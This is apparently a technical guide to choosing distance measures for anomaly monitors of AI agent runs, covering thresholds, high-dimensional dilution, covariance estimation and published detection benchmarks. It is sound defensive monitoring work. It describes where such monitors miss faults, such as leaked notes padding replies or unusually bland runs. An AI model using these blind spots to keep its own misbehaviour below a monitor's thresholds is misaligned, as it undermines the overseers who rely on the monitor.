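Cosine distance ignores length, so a runaway agent that makes 100 calls and uses 200 thousand tokens, ten times the average of each, has a distance of 0 from the average run. Kulkarni (2026), in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres*, gives a medical example in which a weak and a strong response to treatment have the same pattern but very different biological significance. For an agent, an operator can keep cosine distance for the mix of actions and add a simple limit on total calls and tokens.

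Short runs cause many of the false alarms from cosine distance. Suppose normal runs split their calls evenly between two tools. A run with six calls to one tool and four to the other has a distance of 0.02, but a run whose task needs only one call has a distance of 0.29, because one call can't be split.

Cosine distance also depends on units when features are on different scales. Counting tokens singly instead of in thousands would reduce run B's distance from 0.016 to about 0.00000003, so a threshold chosen for the larger unit would never raise an alarm. If the baseline average is first subtracted from every run, as people often do when standardising, the new baseline average is the zero vector. That vector has no direction, so the cosine distance from it is undefined.

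### Effects on false alarms and misses

All the percentages in this part are for normal runs that follow a two-feature bell curve with known averages, standard deviations and correlation. Real counts are usually skewed, so real rates will differ.

Under this assumption, the squared Mahalanobis distance exceeds a threshold c with probability e^(−c/2), so the 1% threshold is 9.21, the chi-squared value for two features. Using 9.21 with the squared standardised Euclidean distance gives too many false alarms, as it did for the ten features that rose and fell together. With a correlation of 0.9, that distance behaves like 1.9 times one chi-squared variable plus 0.1 times another, each with one degree of freedom. Its average is still 2, but nearly all of its variation comes from the first variable, so very large values are more common. About 2.9% of normal runs exceed the threshold. A service with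 1,000 normal runs a day would get about 29 false alarms a day instead of 10.

A stricter threshold makes the relative error worse. For an intended false alarm rate of 0.1%, the chi-squared threshold is 13.8, but about 0.7% of normal runs have a standardised distance above it, which is seven times the intended rate.

Setting each threshold to give a true false-alarm rate of 1% removes this error. The 1% threshold for the squared standardised distance is about 12.7. The table gives the share of runs that raise an alarm if the agent's behaviour then changes in one of four ways, with everything else unchanged:

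| | Euclidean | Standardised Euclidean | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% threshold (squared, except cosine) | 129 | 12.7 | 9.21 | 0.0058 |
| Runs now centred on A | 29% | 30% | 22% | under 0.1% |
| Runs now centred on B | 4% | 2% | 94% | 93% |
| Same calls, 30% more tokens | 10% | 5% | 71% | 36% |
| Correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.7 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 10% | 10% |

The threshold came from runs before the change, so these percentages are detection rates if the change is a fault and false-alarm rates if it is harmless. For example, a new model version that writes 30% more text but does the job equally well would set off the Mahalanobis monitor on 71% of its runs and the standardised one on 5%, so the operator would have to recalibrate the Mahalanobis monitor. But if the extra text came from an agent leaking internal notes into its replies, the standardised monitor would miss 95%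 of the affected runs.

The large gap in the row for B comes from the difference in area between the two regions. Both contain 99% of normal runs, but in standardised units the circle for the standardised distance has an area of about 40 and the Mahalanobis ellipse an area of about 12.6. More than two-thirds of the circle is outside the ellipse, where almost no normal runs fall, and the standardised distance can miss runs like B there. But the ellipse extends further than the circle in the direction of A, which is why Mahalanobis distance does a little worse on longer runs.

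If the operator knew the direction of the shift in advance, the best possible test with a 1% false-alarm rate would detect about 39% of the runs centred on A and 98% of those centred on B. Runs centred on A are hard to detect with any formula because they overlap heavily with long normal runs. Comparing a whole batch of runs with the baseline would catch the shift to A more easily.

The example favours cosine distance in one respect, because the average vector points in nearly the same direction as the main variation. If most normal runs had a fixed overhead of 15 thousand tokens, longer runs would have different proportions from shorter ones, and cosine distance would raise false alarms on some of them.

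### Vectors of length one

For many text embeddings, choosing between cosine and Euclidean distance makes no difference. The encoder's developer often scales every vector to length one. Expanding the squared Euclidean distance between two such vectors gives

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x · y = 2 − 2x · y = 2 × cosine distance.

Kulkarni illustrates this with the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which both have length one. Their cosine distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and their squared Euclidean distance is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4.

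When embeddings have length one, squared Euclidean distance is always twice cosine distance, so both put runs in the same order. A threshold of 0.2 on cosine distance flags the same runs as a threshold of 0.4 on squared Euclidean distance, with the same false alarms and misses. OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* states that its embeddings have length one by default and that the two distances give identical rankings.

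The average of several unit vectors is shorter than one, unless they all point the same way. If m is that average and θ is the angle between m and the run's unit vector, the squared Euclidean distance between them is 1 + ‖m‖² − 2‖m‖ cos θ. With a single baseline, ‖m‖ is fixed, so Euclidean and cosine distance rank runs in the same order. If the operator has a separate baseline for each task type but a single threshold, the averages have different lengths and the two distances can disagree about which runs to flag. Scaling every average to length one restores the equivalence. Standardising individual embedding features also breaks the equivalence, because it changes the directions of the vectors.

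Distances that produce the same ranking aren't necessarily meaningful. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine similarities can be arbitrary for some learned vectors. Their main case is a recommender system that multiplies a user's vector by an item's vector to predict a preference. Doubling one number in every user vector and halving the matching number in every item vector leaves all predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items. Two versions of the system with identical predictions can therefore differ in which items have similar vectors.

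*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result but attributes it to the training method. If training keeps every vector at length one, this freedom to rescale disappears. Many text encoders are trained this way. Scaling vectors to length one after training is not enough, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected their directions.

This argument supports cosine distance more strongly for embeddings from such encoders than for a language model's internal activations, because training usually doesn't constrain those activations in the same way. Operators still need to test cosine distance on their own runs. In tests of *FirstDiff* (2026), a time-series anomaly detector, cosine distance worked much worse on some datasets with one internal representation of the data than with another.

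### Baselines with more than one cluster

All four distances to an average can fail on a mixed baseline, like the one that pooled refund answers with product comparisons. Suppose a feature has two equal-sized clusters of normal values, centred on −5 and +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall average is then 0 and the overall standard deviation is 5.1.

A run at 0 has a Euclidean, standardised and Mahalanobis distance of zero, even though almost no normal runs fall near 0. An ordinary run at 5 has a standardised distance of 0.98. Any threshold that flags the run at 0 would also flag every other run. Accounting for correlations doesn't help, because there is only one feature.

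Cosine distance can fail in a similar way. Kulkarni notes that arrows at 0° and 180° cancel out, so their average has no direction. A useful check is to scale every baseline vector to length one and measure the length of their average, which Kulkarni calls the mean resultant length. It is near 1 when the vectors agree on a direction, and near 0 when they are scattered or form opposing clusters, so that the average direction is a poor reference.

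One minus this length is the average cosine distance of the baseline runs from the average direction, so it is easy to calculate. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) reports this problem in a robot's learned representations, which had no consistent dominant direction. Cosine distance to their average was among the worst measures tested.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the average altogether. The operator stores all the baseline vectors and, for a new run x, calculates

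rₖ(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖,

where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest baseline vector. With 500 baseline runs split evenly between the two clusters and k = 5, a run at 0 typically has a distance of about 2.7. A run in the middle of either cluster has a distance of about 0.025.

Like Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance is larger for run B than for run A. With standardised features and a baseline of 500 runs, the fifth-closest baseline run is typically about 0.28 from run A and 0.87 from run B. Run A has more close neighbours because long runs in the usual proportions are fairly common.

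Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, developed a version of this for image classifiers. They scale each feature vector to length one, score an image by its Euclidean distance to the k-th nearest training image, and set the threshold using only normal images. Nearest-neighbour distance worked poorly in their tests without the scaling. Mahalanobis-based detectors commonly assume that the features of each class follow a bell curve, but a statistical test in the paper rejected this assumption.

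The region inside a threshold is every point with at least k baseline runs within a certain radius. It can have any shape, including separate pieces. The test doesn't assume a bell curve or need an inverse matrix, but the operator has to store the baseline and search it for every run. Sun and colleagues report that search libraries can do this in milliseconds even with billions of stored vectors.

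Nearest-neighbour distance has several drawbacks:

- It inherits the unit problem from Euclidean distance, so features on different scales need standardising first.
- Rare but legitimate task types cause false alarms. If only three baseline runs involve address changes and k is 5, every address change has to look outside its own type for the fifth neighbour.
- A small k makes the baseline easy to contaminate. With k = 1, a single bad run in the baseline gives later copies of it a distance near zero. With k = 5, it takes five similar bad runs to do this.

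The choice of k is therefore a compromise. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 with 50,000 training images and k = 200 on another dataset, after trying values from 1 to 5,000. An operator with 500 baseline runs would need a much smaller k.

A run with no close neighbours might also be a new kind of legitimate request. *Evidence-based anomaly detection in clinical domains* describes a method that does not use a case's k best matches to judge it if its average distance to them is significantly different from the averages for other cases. A monitor could likewise label such runs separately instead of counting them as probable faults.

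If the operator knows the clusters, they can also measure the distance to the closest cluster centre. The run at 0 is then 5 standard deviations from both centres. Kamoi and Kobayashi describe a widely used detector that does this with Mahalanobis distance, one centre per class and a shared covariance matrix. In most of their tests, however, the detector worked almost as well when they replaced all the centres with a single average.

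That result is compatible with the two-cluster example because the anomalies were different. The unfamiliar images stood out in directions where the classes hardly vary, so a single average was good enough. Accounting for multiple clusters matters when an anomaly falls in the gap between them. An operator can look for such gaps by plotting the baseline along its main directions before choosing a distance.

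### A first choice for each kind of vector

These are starting points, and the operator should compare at least two distances on held-out runs before settling on one.

| Behaviour vector | First choice | Main thing to watch |
|---|---|---|
| A few counts and durations, with several hundred normal runs | Mahalanobis | Harmless changes in how features vary together |
| The same features, with few normal runs | Standardised Euclidean | Tools that almost never appear in the baseline |
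| Mix of tool calls, where run length varies for good reasons | Cosine, plus a limit on length | Runs with only one or two calls |
| Text embeddings of length one | Cosine or Euclidean, which rank runs identically | Several topics sharing one average |
| Internal activations | Standardised Euclidean | Correlations, which it ignores |
| Any vector with several unlabelled clusters | Nearest-neighbour, after scaling | Rare legitimate task types |
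| Text, uncertainty and action features together | A separate distance for each group | A threshold that allows for taking the largest |

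## Vectors with hundreds of dimensions

The example with tool calls and tokens had two features. Text embeddings usually have several hundred, and Naagarajan and Streif's activation vectors have 4,096. With that many dimensions, a monitor can miss a shift that would be obvious in two dimensions, even if the operator knows the baseline's averages and correlations exactly. In practice the operator has to estimate them, and doing so from a few hundred runs can raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to nearly 30%.

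All the percentages worked out here again assume that normal runs follow a bell curve.

### Dilution

Run B has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 20 from the baseline average, and the monitor detects 94% of runs centred there. Suppose the operator adds 98 features that the fault doesn't affect to the original two. For d features, the squared distance of a normal run averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d), so the average rises from 2 to 100 and the standard deviation from 2 to 14. The fault still adds only 20 to the average. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is now 135.8, while shifted runs average 120, and the monitor detects only 17% of them. With 1,000 features, it detects 3%.

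These rates come from the noncentral chi-squared distribution, which the squared distance of a shifted run follows. Its average here is d + 20 and its variance is 2d + 80. The last column of the table shows a different kind of fault, which moves every feature by half a standard deviation (the features are independent):

| Features | 1% threshold (squared) | Detection, fixed shift of squared length 20 | Detection, every feature shifts |
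|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2 | 94% | 2% |
| 10 | 23.2 | 74% | 4% |
| 100 | 135.8 | 17% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1,107 | 3% | 99.7% |

Extra features help in the last column because each one adds to the shift, whose squared length grows from 0.5 with two features to 250 with 1,000. To detect half of the shifted runs, the monitor needs a squared length of about 37 with 100 features and about 108 with 1,000, so the requirement grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. Adding features therefore makes it easier to detect faults that change every feature a little, but harder to detect faults that change only a few features a lot.

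Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen (2016), in *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control*, prove a general version of this for outliers that differ from normal data in only a few directions. The average gap between an outlier's squared distance and a normal point's doesn't depend on the number of features p, but the gap's standard deviation grows like 2√p. Their formula therefore implies that the chance of the outlier having the larger distance falls towards one half, not towards zero as they describe. For a squared shift of 20, this chance, which is the monitor's AUROC, is 99.7% with two features, 82% with 100 and 62% with 1,000.

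A better estimate of the covariance matrix doesn't prevent dilution, since the proof uses the true matrix. Archimbaud and colleagues also simulated 1,000 observations, 20 of them shifted, with 6, 25 and 50 features. The outliers became harder to separate as features were added, both with the ordinary covariance matrix and with one that is less affected by outliers.

To address this, they look for the few directions in which a small number of observations are extreme. They compare the ordinary covariance matrix with a second matrix that gives more weight to distant observations, and measure distance only along the directions where the two differ most. The outliers have to be in the data for this to work, so the method suits a review of last month's runs better than a monitor with a clean baseline. They designed it for data with at most about 2% outliers and more observations than features.

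### Too few runs for the covariance matrix

The covariance matrix of 100 features contains 5,050 separate variances and covariances, and that of 4,096 activations contains about 8.4 million. If the operator estimates the matrix from n baseline runs with p features, a new normal run's squared Mahalanobis distance no longer follows the chi-squared distribution. It follows a scaled F distribution:

D² ~ [p(n + 1)(n − 1) / (n(n − p))] × F(p, n − p).

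The 1% threshold is the same factor multiplied by the 99th percentile of F(p, n − p). *Multivariate Control Charts* gives this threshold for monitoring individual items after an initial study of the process.

With 500 runs and 100 features, the factor is 125. A new normal run has an average squared distance of about 126, although nothing is wrong with it. The chi-squared threshold of 135.8 then flags about 29% of normal runs instead of 1%. The 99th percentile of F(100, 400) is about 1.42, so the correct threshold is about 178. The error shrinks slowly as the baseline grows:

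| Baseline runs (100 features) | Average squared distance of a new normal run | False alarms at 135.8 | Correct 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 204 | 97% | 320 |
| 500 | 126 | 29% | 178 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 8% | 154 |
| 5,000 | 102 | 1.6% | 139 |

The errors don't cancel because the distance divides by the estimated variances. Suppose normal runs have a variance of 1 in every direction. A standard result on random matrices implies that the variances estimated from 500 runs along the estimated principal directions will range from about 0.31 to 2.1. Ordinary variation in the direction with the lowest estimate then counts more than three times as much as it should. Variation in the direction with the highest estimate counts about half as much as it should, but this reduction is too small to offset the increase.

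The F threshold restores the false-alarm rate, averaged over the baselines the operator might have collected, but it doesn't restore the lost information. In 100 dimensions, the detection rate for the fixed shift with a squared length of 20 was 17% with a known covariance matrix. It falls to about 13% with 500 baseline runs and the threshold of 178.

People still use the chi-squared distribution with estimated covariances, which can be harmless with a few features and thousands of cases. Elfadaly, Garthwaite and Crawford (2016), in *On point estimation of the abnormality of a Mahalanobis index*, list examples from satellite imaging, laboratory chemistry and a study of West Nile virus in Los Angeles. They also studied how to estimate the share of the population that is more unusual than a given case, a figure a monitor might show the reviewer next to an alarm. In their simulations, probabilities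 taken directly from the F or chi-squared distribution were biased estimates of that share, so a threshold that gives the right false-alarm rate doesn't also give the reviewer a reliable percentage.

If the baseline has no more runs than features, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) covers this problem in chatbots that must recognise requests outside their job. The text embeddings had 768 dimensions, and one test had only 60 example requests. Sixty points vary in at most 59 directions, so the estimated variance was zero in at least 709. The usual workaround, the pseudoinverse, gives those directions no weight, so a request could differ from the baseline in them without changing its distance.

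To isolate the cause, one experiment kept the same embedding model, trained on the 60 examples, and changed only the number of points used to estimate the covariance matrix. Increasing that number from 60 to about 30,000 raised the AUROC from 0.850 to 0.989 and cut the false-alarm rate at a 95% detection rate from 38% to 4%. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 points. Because the embeddings have 768 dimensions, this suggests that their useful variation lay in far fewer than 768 directions.

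### Scoring the baseline against itself

Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of the baseline runs' distances, instead of using the formulas, makes the false-alarm rate worse if the same runs were also used to calculate the averages and the covariance matrix. Each run pulls the averages towards itself and stretches the covariance matrix in its own direction, so its distance comes out too small.

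The squared distances of the fitted runs follow a different distribution:

D² ~ [(n − 1)² / n] × Beta(p/2, (n − p − 1)/2).

*Calculating the Chart Statistic*, a page of statistical software documentation, credits this result to Gnanadesikan and Kettenring (1972), who built on Wilks (1962). With 500 runs and 100 features, the 99th percentile is about 131. Using it as the threshold flags about 37.5% of new normal runs, even more than the chi-squared threshold does.

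The baseline scores do not show the problem. Their average is exactly p(n − 1)/n for any data, which here is 99.8, close to the textbook value of 100. In the extreme case of 101 runs and 100 features, every baseline run has the same squared distance, 99.0, and practically every new run exceeds it.

The formula is still useful for checking whether the data follow a bell curve, which an operator can do before relying on the F threshold. *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) points out that this can be tested by comparing the scores of a whole sample with their expected distribution.

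Leave-one-out scoring removes the bias by measuring each run against a baseline built from all the others. The operator doesn't have to recalculate the matrix 500 times, because there is a direct conversion from the self-scored distance D² to the leave-one-out distance:

D²(left out) = n²(n − 2)D² / [(n − 1)((n − 1)² − nD²)].

For n = 500, leave-one-out scoring changes 131 to 178, which matches the F threshold. It also works when the data don't follow a bell curve, but the runs must be independent. If the baseline contains ten attempts at the same task, leaving out one still leaves nine near-copies, so the operator should leave out all ten together.

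Held-out scoring is simpler and works with any distance, but it leaves fewer runs for fitting. Fitting on 400 runs and keeping 100 for the threshold raises the correct threshold from 178 to about 192, which lowers detection a little. Only about one of the 100 held-out runs falls above the 1% threshold, so the estimate of that threshold is very rough.

Simpler distances have a milder version of the same bias, as Naagarajan and Streif's leave-one-out results showed. With nearest-neighbour distance, a baseline run must not count as its own neighbour, since its distance to itself is always zero.

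### Other remedies and what they cost

Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance matrix S with a simple matrix that is certain to have an inverse:

Σ(shrunk) = (1 − α)S + α × (average variance) × I,

where I is the identity matrix and α is between 0 and 1. If the average variance is 1 and α is 0.1, a direction with an estimated variance of zero gets a variance of 0.1, and the distance becomes computable. Ledoit and Wolf (2004) derived a formula for choosing α from the data so as to minimise the expected squared error between the shrunk matrix and the true one. It remains in current use. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026), for example, applies it to the features of an image model.

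Shrinkage makes the test less sensitive along directions in which normal runs truly vary very little. Suppose a direction has a variance of 0.01 and a run is 0.5 away from the average along it. Without shrinkage, this deviation adds 0.25/0.01 = 25 to the squared distance. With α = 0.1, the variance becomes 0.109 and the deviation adds only 2.3. After shrinkage, the squared distance also no longer matches the F distribution exactly, so the operator has to set the threshold from held-out or leave-one-out scores. Because shrinkage pulls all variances towards one average, the operator should standardise features with different units first.

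A diagonal covariance matrix ignores all correlations and gives the standardised Euclidean distance. It needs 100 variances instead of 5,050 values, and 500 runs are enough to estimate each variance to within about 6%. If the 100 features are independent, a new normal run has an average squared distance of 100.6 instead of 126. As with two features, the distance misses runs like B, and correlations make the chi-squared threshold inaccurate. With very few runs, ignoring the correlations may barely affect detection. In the test with 60 requests, Talur and colleagues got an AUROC of about 0.94 with either a diagonal or a shrunk matrix, against about 0.85 without a correction.

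Projection replaces the vector with its position along a few directions. It helps with dilution and covariance estimation, but only if the anomaly shows up along the directions the operator keeps. Suppose the squared shift of 20 lies entirely within ten of 100 directions. Keeping those ten raises the detection rate from 17% to 74%. If the shift is spread evenly over all 100, any ten contain a squared shift of only 2, and the rate falls from 17% to about 3%.

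Researchers disagree about which directions to keep. *ReMaD* (2026), a method for adapting image classifiers to new data, drops directions with little variance because the Mahalanobis distance would magnify their noise. But Kamoi and Kobayashi found nearly all of the useful signal in such directions. Using only the nine directions with the most variance, which held about 70% of the total variance, worked slightly worse than Euclidean distance on all the features. The size of the baseline probably explains much of the conflict. Kamoi and Kobayashi had 50,000 training images for 512 features, enough to estimate even the smallest variances to within about 20%. An operator with 500 runs can't estimate them at all, so the low-variance directions are mostly noise. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that one detector with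 a full covariance matrix stopped improving once it had 128 dimensions, so projecting onto a moderate number of dimensions may do little harm.

Vectors can differ in length between runs for reasons unrelated to the fault. Suppose the 100 features are centred on zero, and half of the normal runs have vectors 10% longer than usual while the other half have vectors 10% shorter. The covariance matrix reflects only the average of the two groups, so about 8.5% of normal runs exceed the 1% chi-squared threshold, nearly all of them from the longer group. Length normalisation removes this difference by scaling every vector to length one before fitting the baseline. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, describe a detector by Müller and Hein that does this for image features, and explain that the scaled features fit the bell-curve assumption better. As with cosine distance, the length then needs its own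 limit. Scaling doesn't reduce the number of features, so dilution and estimation error remain.

### Concentration of distances

Distances between points become relatively more alike as the number of features grows, an effect called distance concentration. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) describes the effect and cites an early study by Beyer and colleagues (1999). With two independent standardised features, two random normal runs are on average 1.8 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.9. With 100 features the average is 14.1, and with 1,000 it is 44.7, but the standard deviation stays close to 1.0. The standard deviation therefore falls from about half of the average distance to about 2%.

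This leaves little room between normal runs and the threshold. The 1% threshold for distance (not squared) is about 2.6 times the median distance of a normal run with two features, but only 17% above the median with 100 features and 5% above it with 1,000. A harmless software update that made every deviation from the average 5% larger would put about half of all normal runs over the threshold with 1,000 features, but would raise the false-alarm rate only from 1% to about 1.5% with two. Operators with long vectors therefore need to recalibrate after changes that would hardly affect a monitor with a few counts.

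Concentration also means that practically no normal run is close to the average. With 1,000 features, the squared distance of a normal run averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. A run with a squared distance of 700 is therefore more than six standard deviations below the mean. An agent that gives the same bland answer to everything might produce distances this small. A monitor with only an upper threshold would miss it, but a lower threshold is easy to add.

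Real vectors usually behave as if they had fewer dimensions than they do, because their features are correlated. The number of dimensions the data effectively fill is called the intrinsic dimension. Radovanović and colleagues studied one dataset with 216 features and an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 8.5, and another with 5,000 features and an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 149. Calculations that assume independent features therefore tend to overestimate how strongly distances will concentrate in a typical embedding.

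### Hubs among the nearest neighbours

Radovanović and colleagues focused on a separate effect on nearest-neighbour methods. For each point, they counted how many other points have it among their k nearest neighbours. The average count is always k, but in high dimensions a few points, called hubs, appear in far more neighbour lists than the rest, while others, called antihubs, appear in few or none. In a test on 10,000 random points with independent bell-curve features and k set to 5, the skewness of the counts (zero for a symmetrical distribution) was 0.1 with three features, 2.1 with 20 and 19.2 with 100.

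Hubs arise because some points are closer to the centre of the data than others. With 100 independent features, a typical run has a squared distance of 100 from the centre and an average squared distance of 200 from other runs. A run whose squared distance from the centre is only 72, two standard deviations below average, has an average squared distance of 172 from the others. It is therefore closer to almost every other run than a typical run is, so it appears in many nearest-neighbour lists. With only a few features, a point's neighbours depend mostly on its immediate surroundings, and being near the centre hardly matters.

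How much hubs (baseline runs that are among the nearest neighbours of many other runs) affect false alarms depends on how a monitor uses the neighbours. A monitor that flags runs by their distance to the fifth-nearest baseline run only checks whether at least five baseline runs lie within the threshold radius, no matter which five. Hubs matter more if the monitor gives each run the task type of its nearest baseline run and applies that type's threshold, because many runs would get the hub's task type regardless of their actual task. A reviewer who asks for the most similar normal run would also keep seeing the same few examples.

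Projection doesn't necessarily remove hubs. Radovanović and colleagues link hubs to intrinsic dimension, which stays the same if the operator discards only redundant features, and conclude that reducing dimensions may not be an easy fix. Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, instead rescale the distances, for example relative to how far each point usually is from its own neighbours. A precaution that takes less work is to count how often each baseline run appears in the others' nearest-neighbour lists and read the most frequent ones by hand, because a bad run that is also a hub makes many other bad runs look normal.

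## How the distances compare in published tests

Researchers measure how much the choice of distance matters on real data by testing each distance with the same model and data and counting the anomalies it misses. Most published tests of this kind come from out-of-distribution detection, the task of judging whether an input is unlike a model's training data.

The usual test uses a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. The vector is the network's activations just before its final decision, and the baseline is its training images. Researchers mix new photographs from the same categories with photographs from other collections, and check whether those from other collections have larger distances. Because the training images have labels, the distance is normally measured to the nearest category's average.

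Monitoring behaviour is a different task from detecting unfamiliar inputs. A customer who writes in Welsh may be far outside the training data and still get a perfect answer, while the agent that made up an order number was handling an ordinary request. The image tests also have far more data. ImageNet, the most common collection, has over a million training images for vectors of roughly 800 to 2,000 numbers, which is enough to estimate the covariance matrix accurately. Mahalanobis distance therefore avoids most of the estimation error it would have with 500 runs, so the tests probably overstate how well it would work with that little data.

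### What "FPR at 95%" means

In the main benchmarks described here, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of anomalies missed, because the researchers call normal data "positive". An "FPR at 95%" of 47% therefore means that the test missed 47% of anomalies, not that its false-alarm rate was 47%.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set the threshold so that 95% of normal images pass, a false-alarm rate of 5%. They count the anomalies that pass as false positives. Kim and Yoon follow the same convention. A false-positive rate (FPR) of 47% therefore means that the detector misses 47% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

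If a paper calls anomalies "positive", the same phrase means the false-alarm rate that the operator must accept to detect 95% of anomalies. The two readings can give very different figures. Suppose normal distances follow a bell curve centred on 2.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and anomalous distances follow one centred on 3.1 with a standard deviation of 1.2. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor misses 53% of anomalies. To detect 95% of them, it would have to raise alarms on 96% of normal runs. The quickest way to tell which reading applies is to check whether the researchers used normal or anomalous data to fix the 95%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

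### Changing only the distance

Kim and Yoon published the cleanest recent comparison while developing *MahaVar*. They used three image networks (ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B), scaled the vectors to length one, and measured distance to the nearest category average in three ways. L1 distance, which the earlier examples didn't include, adds up the absolute gaps between features without squaring them. The table gives the share of anomalies missed at a 5% false-alarm rate, averaged over the three networks:

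| Source of the anomalies | L1 | Euclidean | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 81.1% | 79.8% | 78.5% |
| NINCO | 66.7% | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 44.9% | 41.6% | 39.2% |
| Texture | 38.2% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| iNaturalist | 31.3% | 24.9% | 22.2% |
| Average | 52.4% | 49.3% | 47.4% |

The three distances rank in the same order in every row, but the average gap between the best and the worst is only five percentage points. For Mahalanobis distance, the gap between the easiest and hardest anomalies is 56 points. None of the three distances detects even 40% of the images in SSB-Hard or NINCO, the "near" collections, which resemble the normal categories most closely.

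The distances differ even less in AUROC, at 0.867, 0.874 and 0.878. Mahalanobis distance still catches about one anomaly in 20 that L1 distance would miss, so an operator who compared only AUROC might underestimate how much the choice matters.

*MahaVar* adds a term that scores an image as more normal when its distances to the 1,000 category averages vary more. A normal image is usually close to one average and far from the others, while an anomalous image tends to be moderately far from all of them. The term reduces the average miss rate from 47.4% to 44.7%, a bigger gain than switching from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance. But Kim and Yoon chose the term's weight using known anomalies, which they acknowledge operators rarely have. They also tried dividing the variance by the nearest distance, which needs no weight. On ResNet-50, this version missed 40.0% of anomalies, compared with 41.3%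 for the tuned version.

### Raw vectors and vectors of length one

Mahalanobis distance does well in that comparison partly because the vectors have length one. Müller and Hein call this combination Mahalanobis++, and Kim and Yoon also tested Mahalanobis distance on the raw vectors. The miss rates at 5% false alarms, averaged over the same five collections, were:

| Distance | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B |
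|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, raw vectors | 83.9% | 56.3% | 48.4% |
| Mahalanobis, length one | 45.1% | 48.3% | 48.9% |
| Nearest-neighbour, length one | 61.4% | 60.4% | 67.4% |

Scaling the vectors prevents nearly half of the misses on ResNet-50 but makes no real difference on ViT-B. With raw vectors, Mahalanobis distance does much worse than nearest-neighbour distance on ResNet-50 and much better on ViT-B, so the best distance is hard to choose without knowing the network.

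The nearest-neighbour results may slightly understate the method's performance. Kim and Yoon searched a random 1% of the training images, about 13 per category, and a fuller search might have found closer neighbours for the normal images.

Müller and Hein ran a broader test on 44 image networks with the same five collections. On average, raw Mahalanobis distance missed 42.5% of anomalies, the length-one version 34.9% and nearest-neighbour distance 48.9%. A detector that uses only the network's confidence in its top category missed 52.7% on average. Raw Mahalanobis distance beat nearest-neighbour distance on 35 of the 44 networks, and the length-one version beat it on all 44.

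Scaling failed to help on three networks, including a ResNet-50 whose miss rate rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. On Kim and Yoon's ResNet-50, which has the same design, scaling cut the miss rate from 83.9% to 45.1%. The two studies used different trained copies of the network, so the difference probably comes from the training recipe. A third ResNet-50, in Müller and Hein's set, was trained by comparing images with one another. It missed 95.5% of anomalies with raw vectors and 44.5% with scaled ones. Knowing the type of model is evidently not enough to predict which distance will work.

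The five collections also contain some images that belong to the normal categories, and a detector that correctly accepts one of these is scored as having missed an anomaly. On NINCO, whose creators removed such images, the average gain from scaling was 10.9 points, compared with 7.6 across all five collections. Operators who label their own test anomalies carelessly will likewise see a smaller difference between good and bad distances.

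### False alarms and blank inputs

With the threshold set on normal data, the choice of distance can't change the overall false-alarm rate, but it can change which normal cases raise the alarms. Müller and Hein found that the normal images one network's detector rejected at the 5% setting came from 634 of the 1,000 categories with raw vectors and from 728 with vectors of length one. If the covariance matrix had suited every category equally well, the rejected images would have come from nearly all the categories.

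This means a monitor can have a seemingly acceptable false-alarm rate of 5% overall while flagging almost no normal refund requests and 20% of normal address changes. Reviewers might then start to ignore alarms about address changes, including the real ones. Counting false alarms by task type is an easy way to notice this. If one distance spreads false alarms more evenly than another, that is a reason to prefer it, even if both miss the same number of anomalies.

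Raw Mahalanobis distance can also miss very simple inputs. Müller and Hein tested three networks on 17 kinds of synthetic image, including plain black ones, and counted a detector as failing on a kind if it missed at least 10% of those images. With raw vectors, the detector failed on 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 kinds in the three networks. With vectors scaled to length one, it failed on none. Blank images tend to produce short activation vectors, which have small distances in many networks. A monitor could miss an agent that does almost nothing in a run for the same reason.

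### When the order changes

In Kim and Yoon's tests, nearest-neighbour distance did better than Mahalanobis distance when there were few categories and worse when there were many. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, it missed 45.7% of anomalies, against 49.6% for Mahalanobis distance on vectors of length one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it missed 78.7%, against 70.3% for Mahalanobis. They suggest that methods that don't assume a bell curve may suit settings with few categories. A monitor with a handful of task types is closer to CIFAR-10 in this respect, though two collections are weak evidence for a general rule.

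The kind of anomaly can matter more. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that, for models that read recordings of the brain's electrical activity, Mahalanobis distance outperformed scores based on the model's predictions on three kinds of corrupted recording: a changed sampling rate, shuffled electrode channels and a changed reference electrode. On a fourth kind, in which a filter removes slow waves, Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance, so the filtered recordings must have tended to have smaller distances than the normal ones. A lower threshold that flags unusually small distances, like the one for an agent that gives the same bland answer to everything, might catch such cases.

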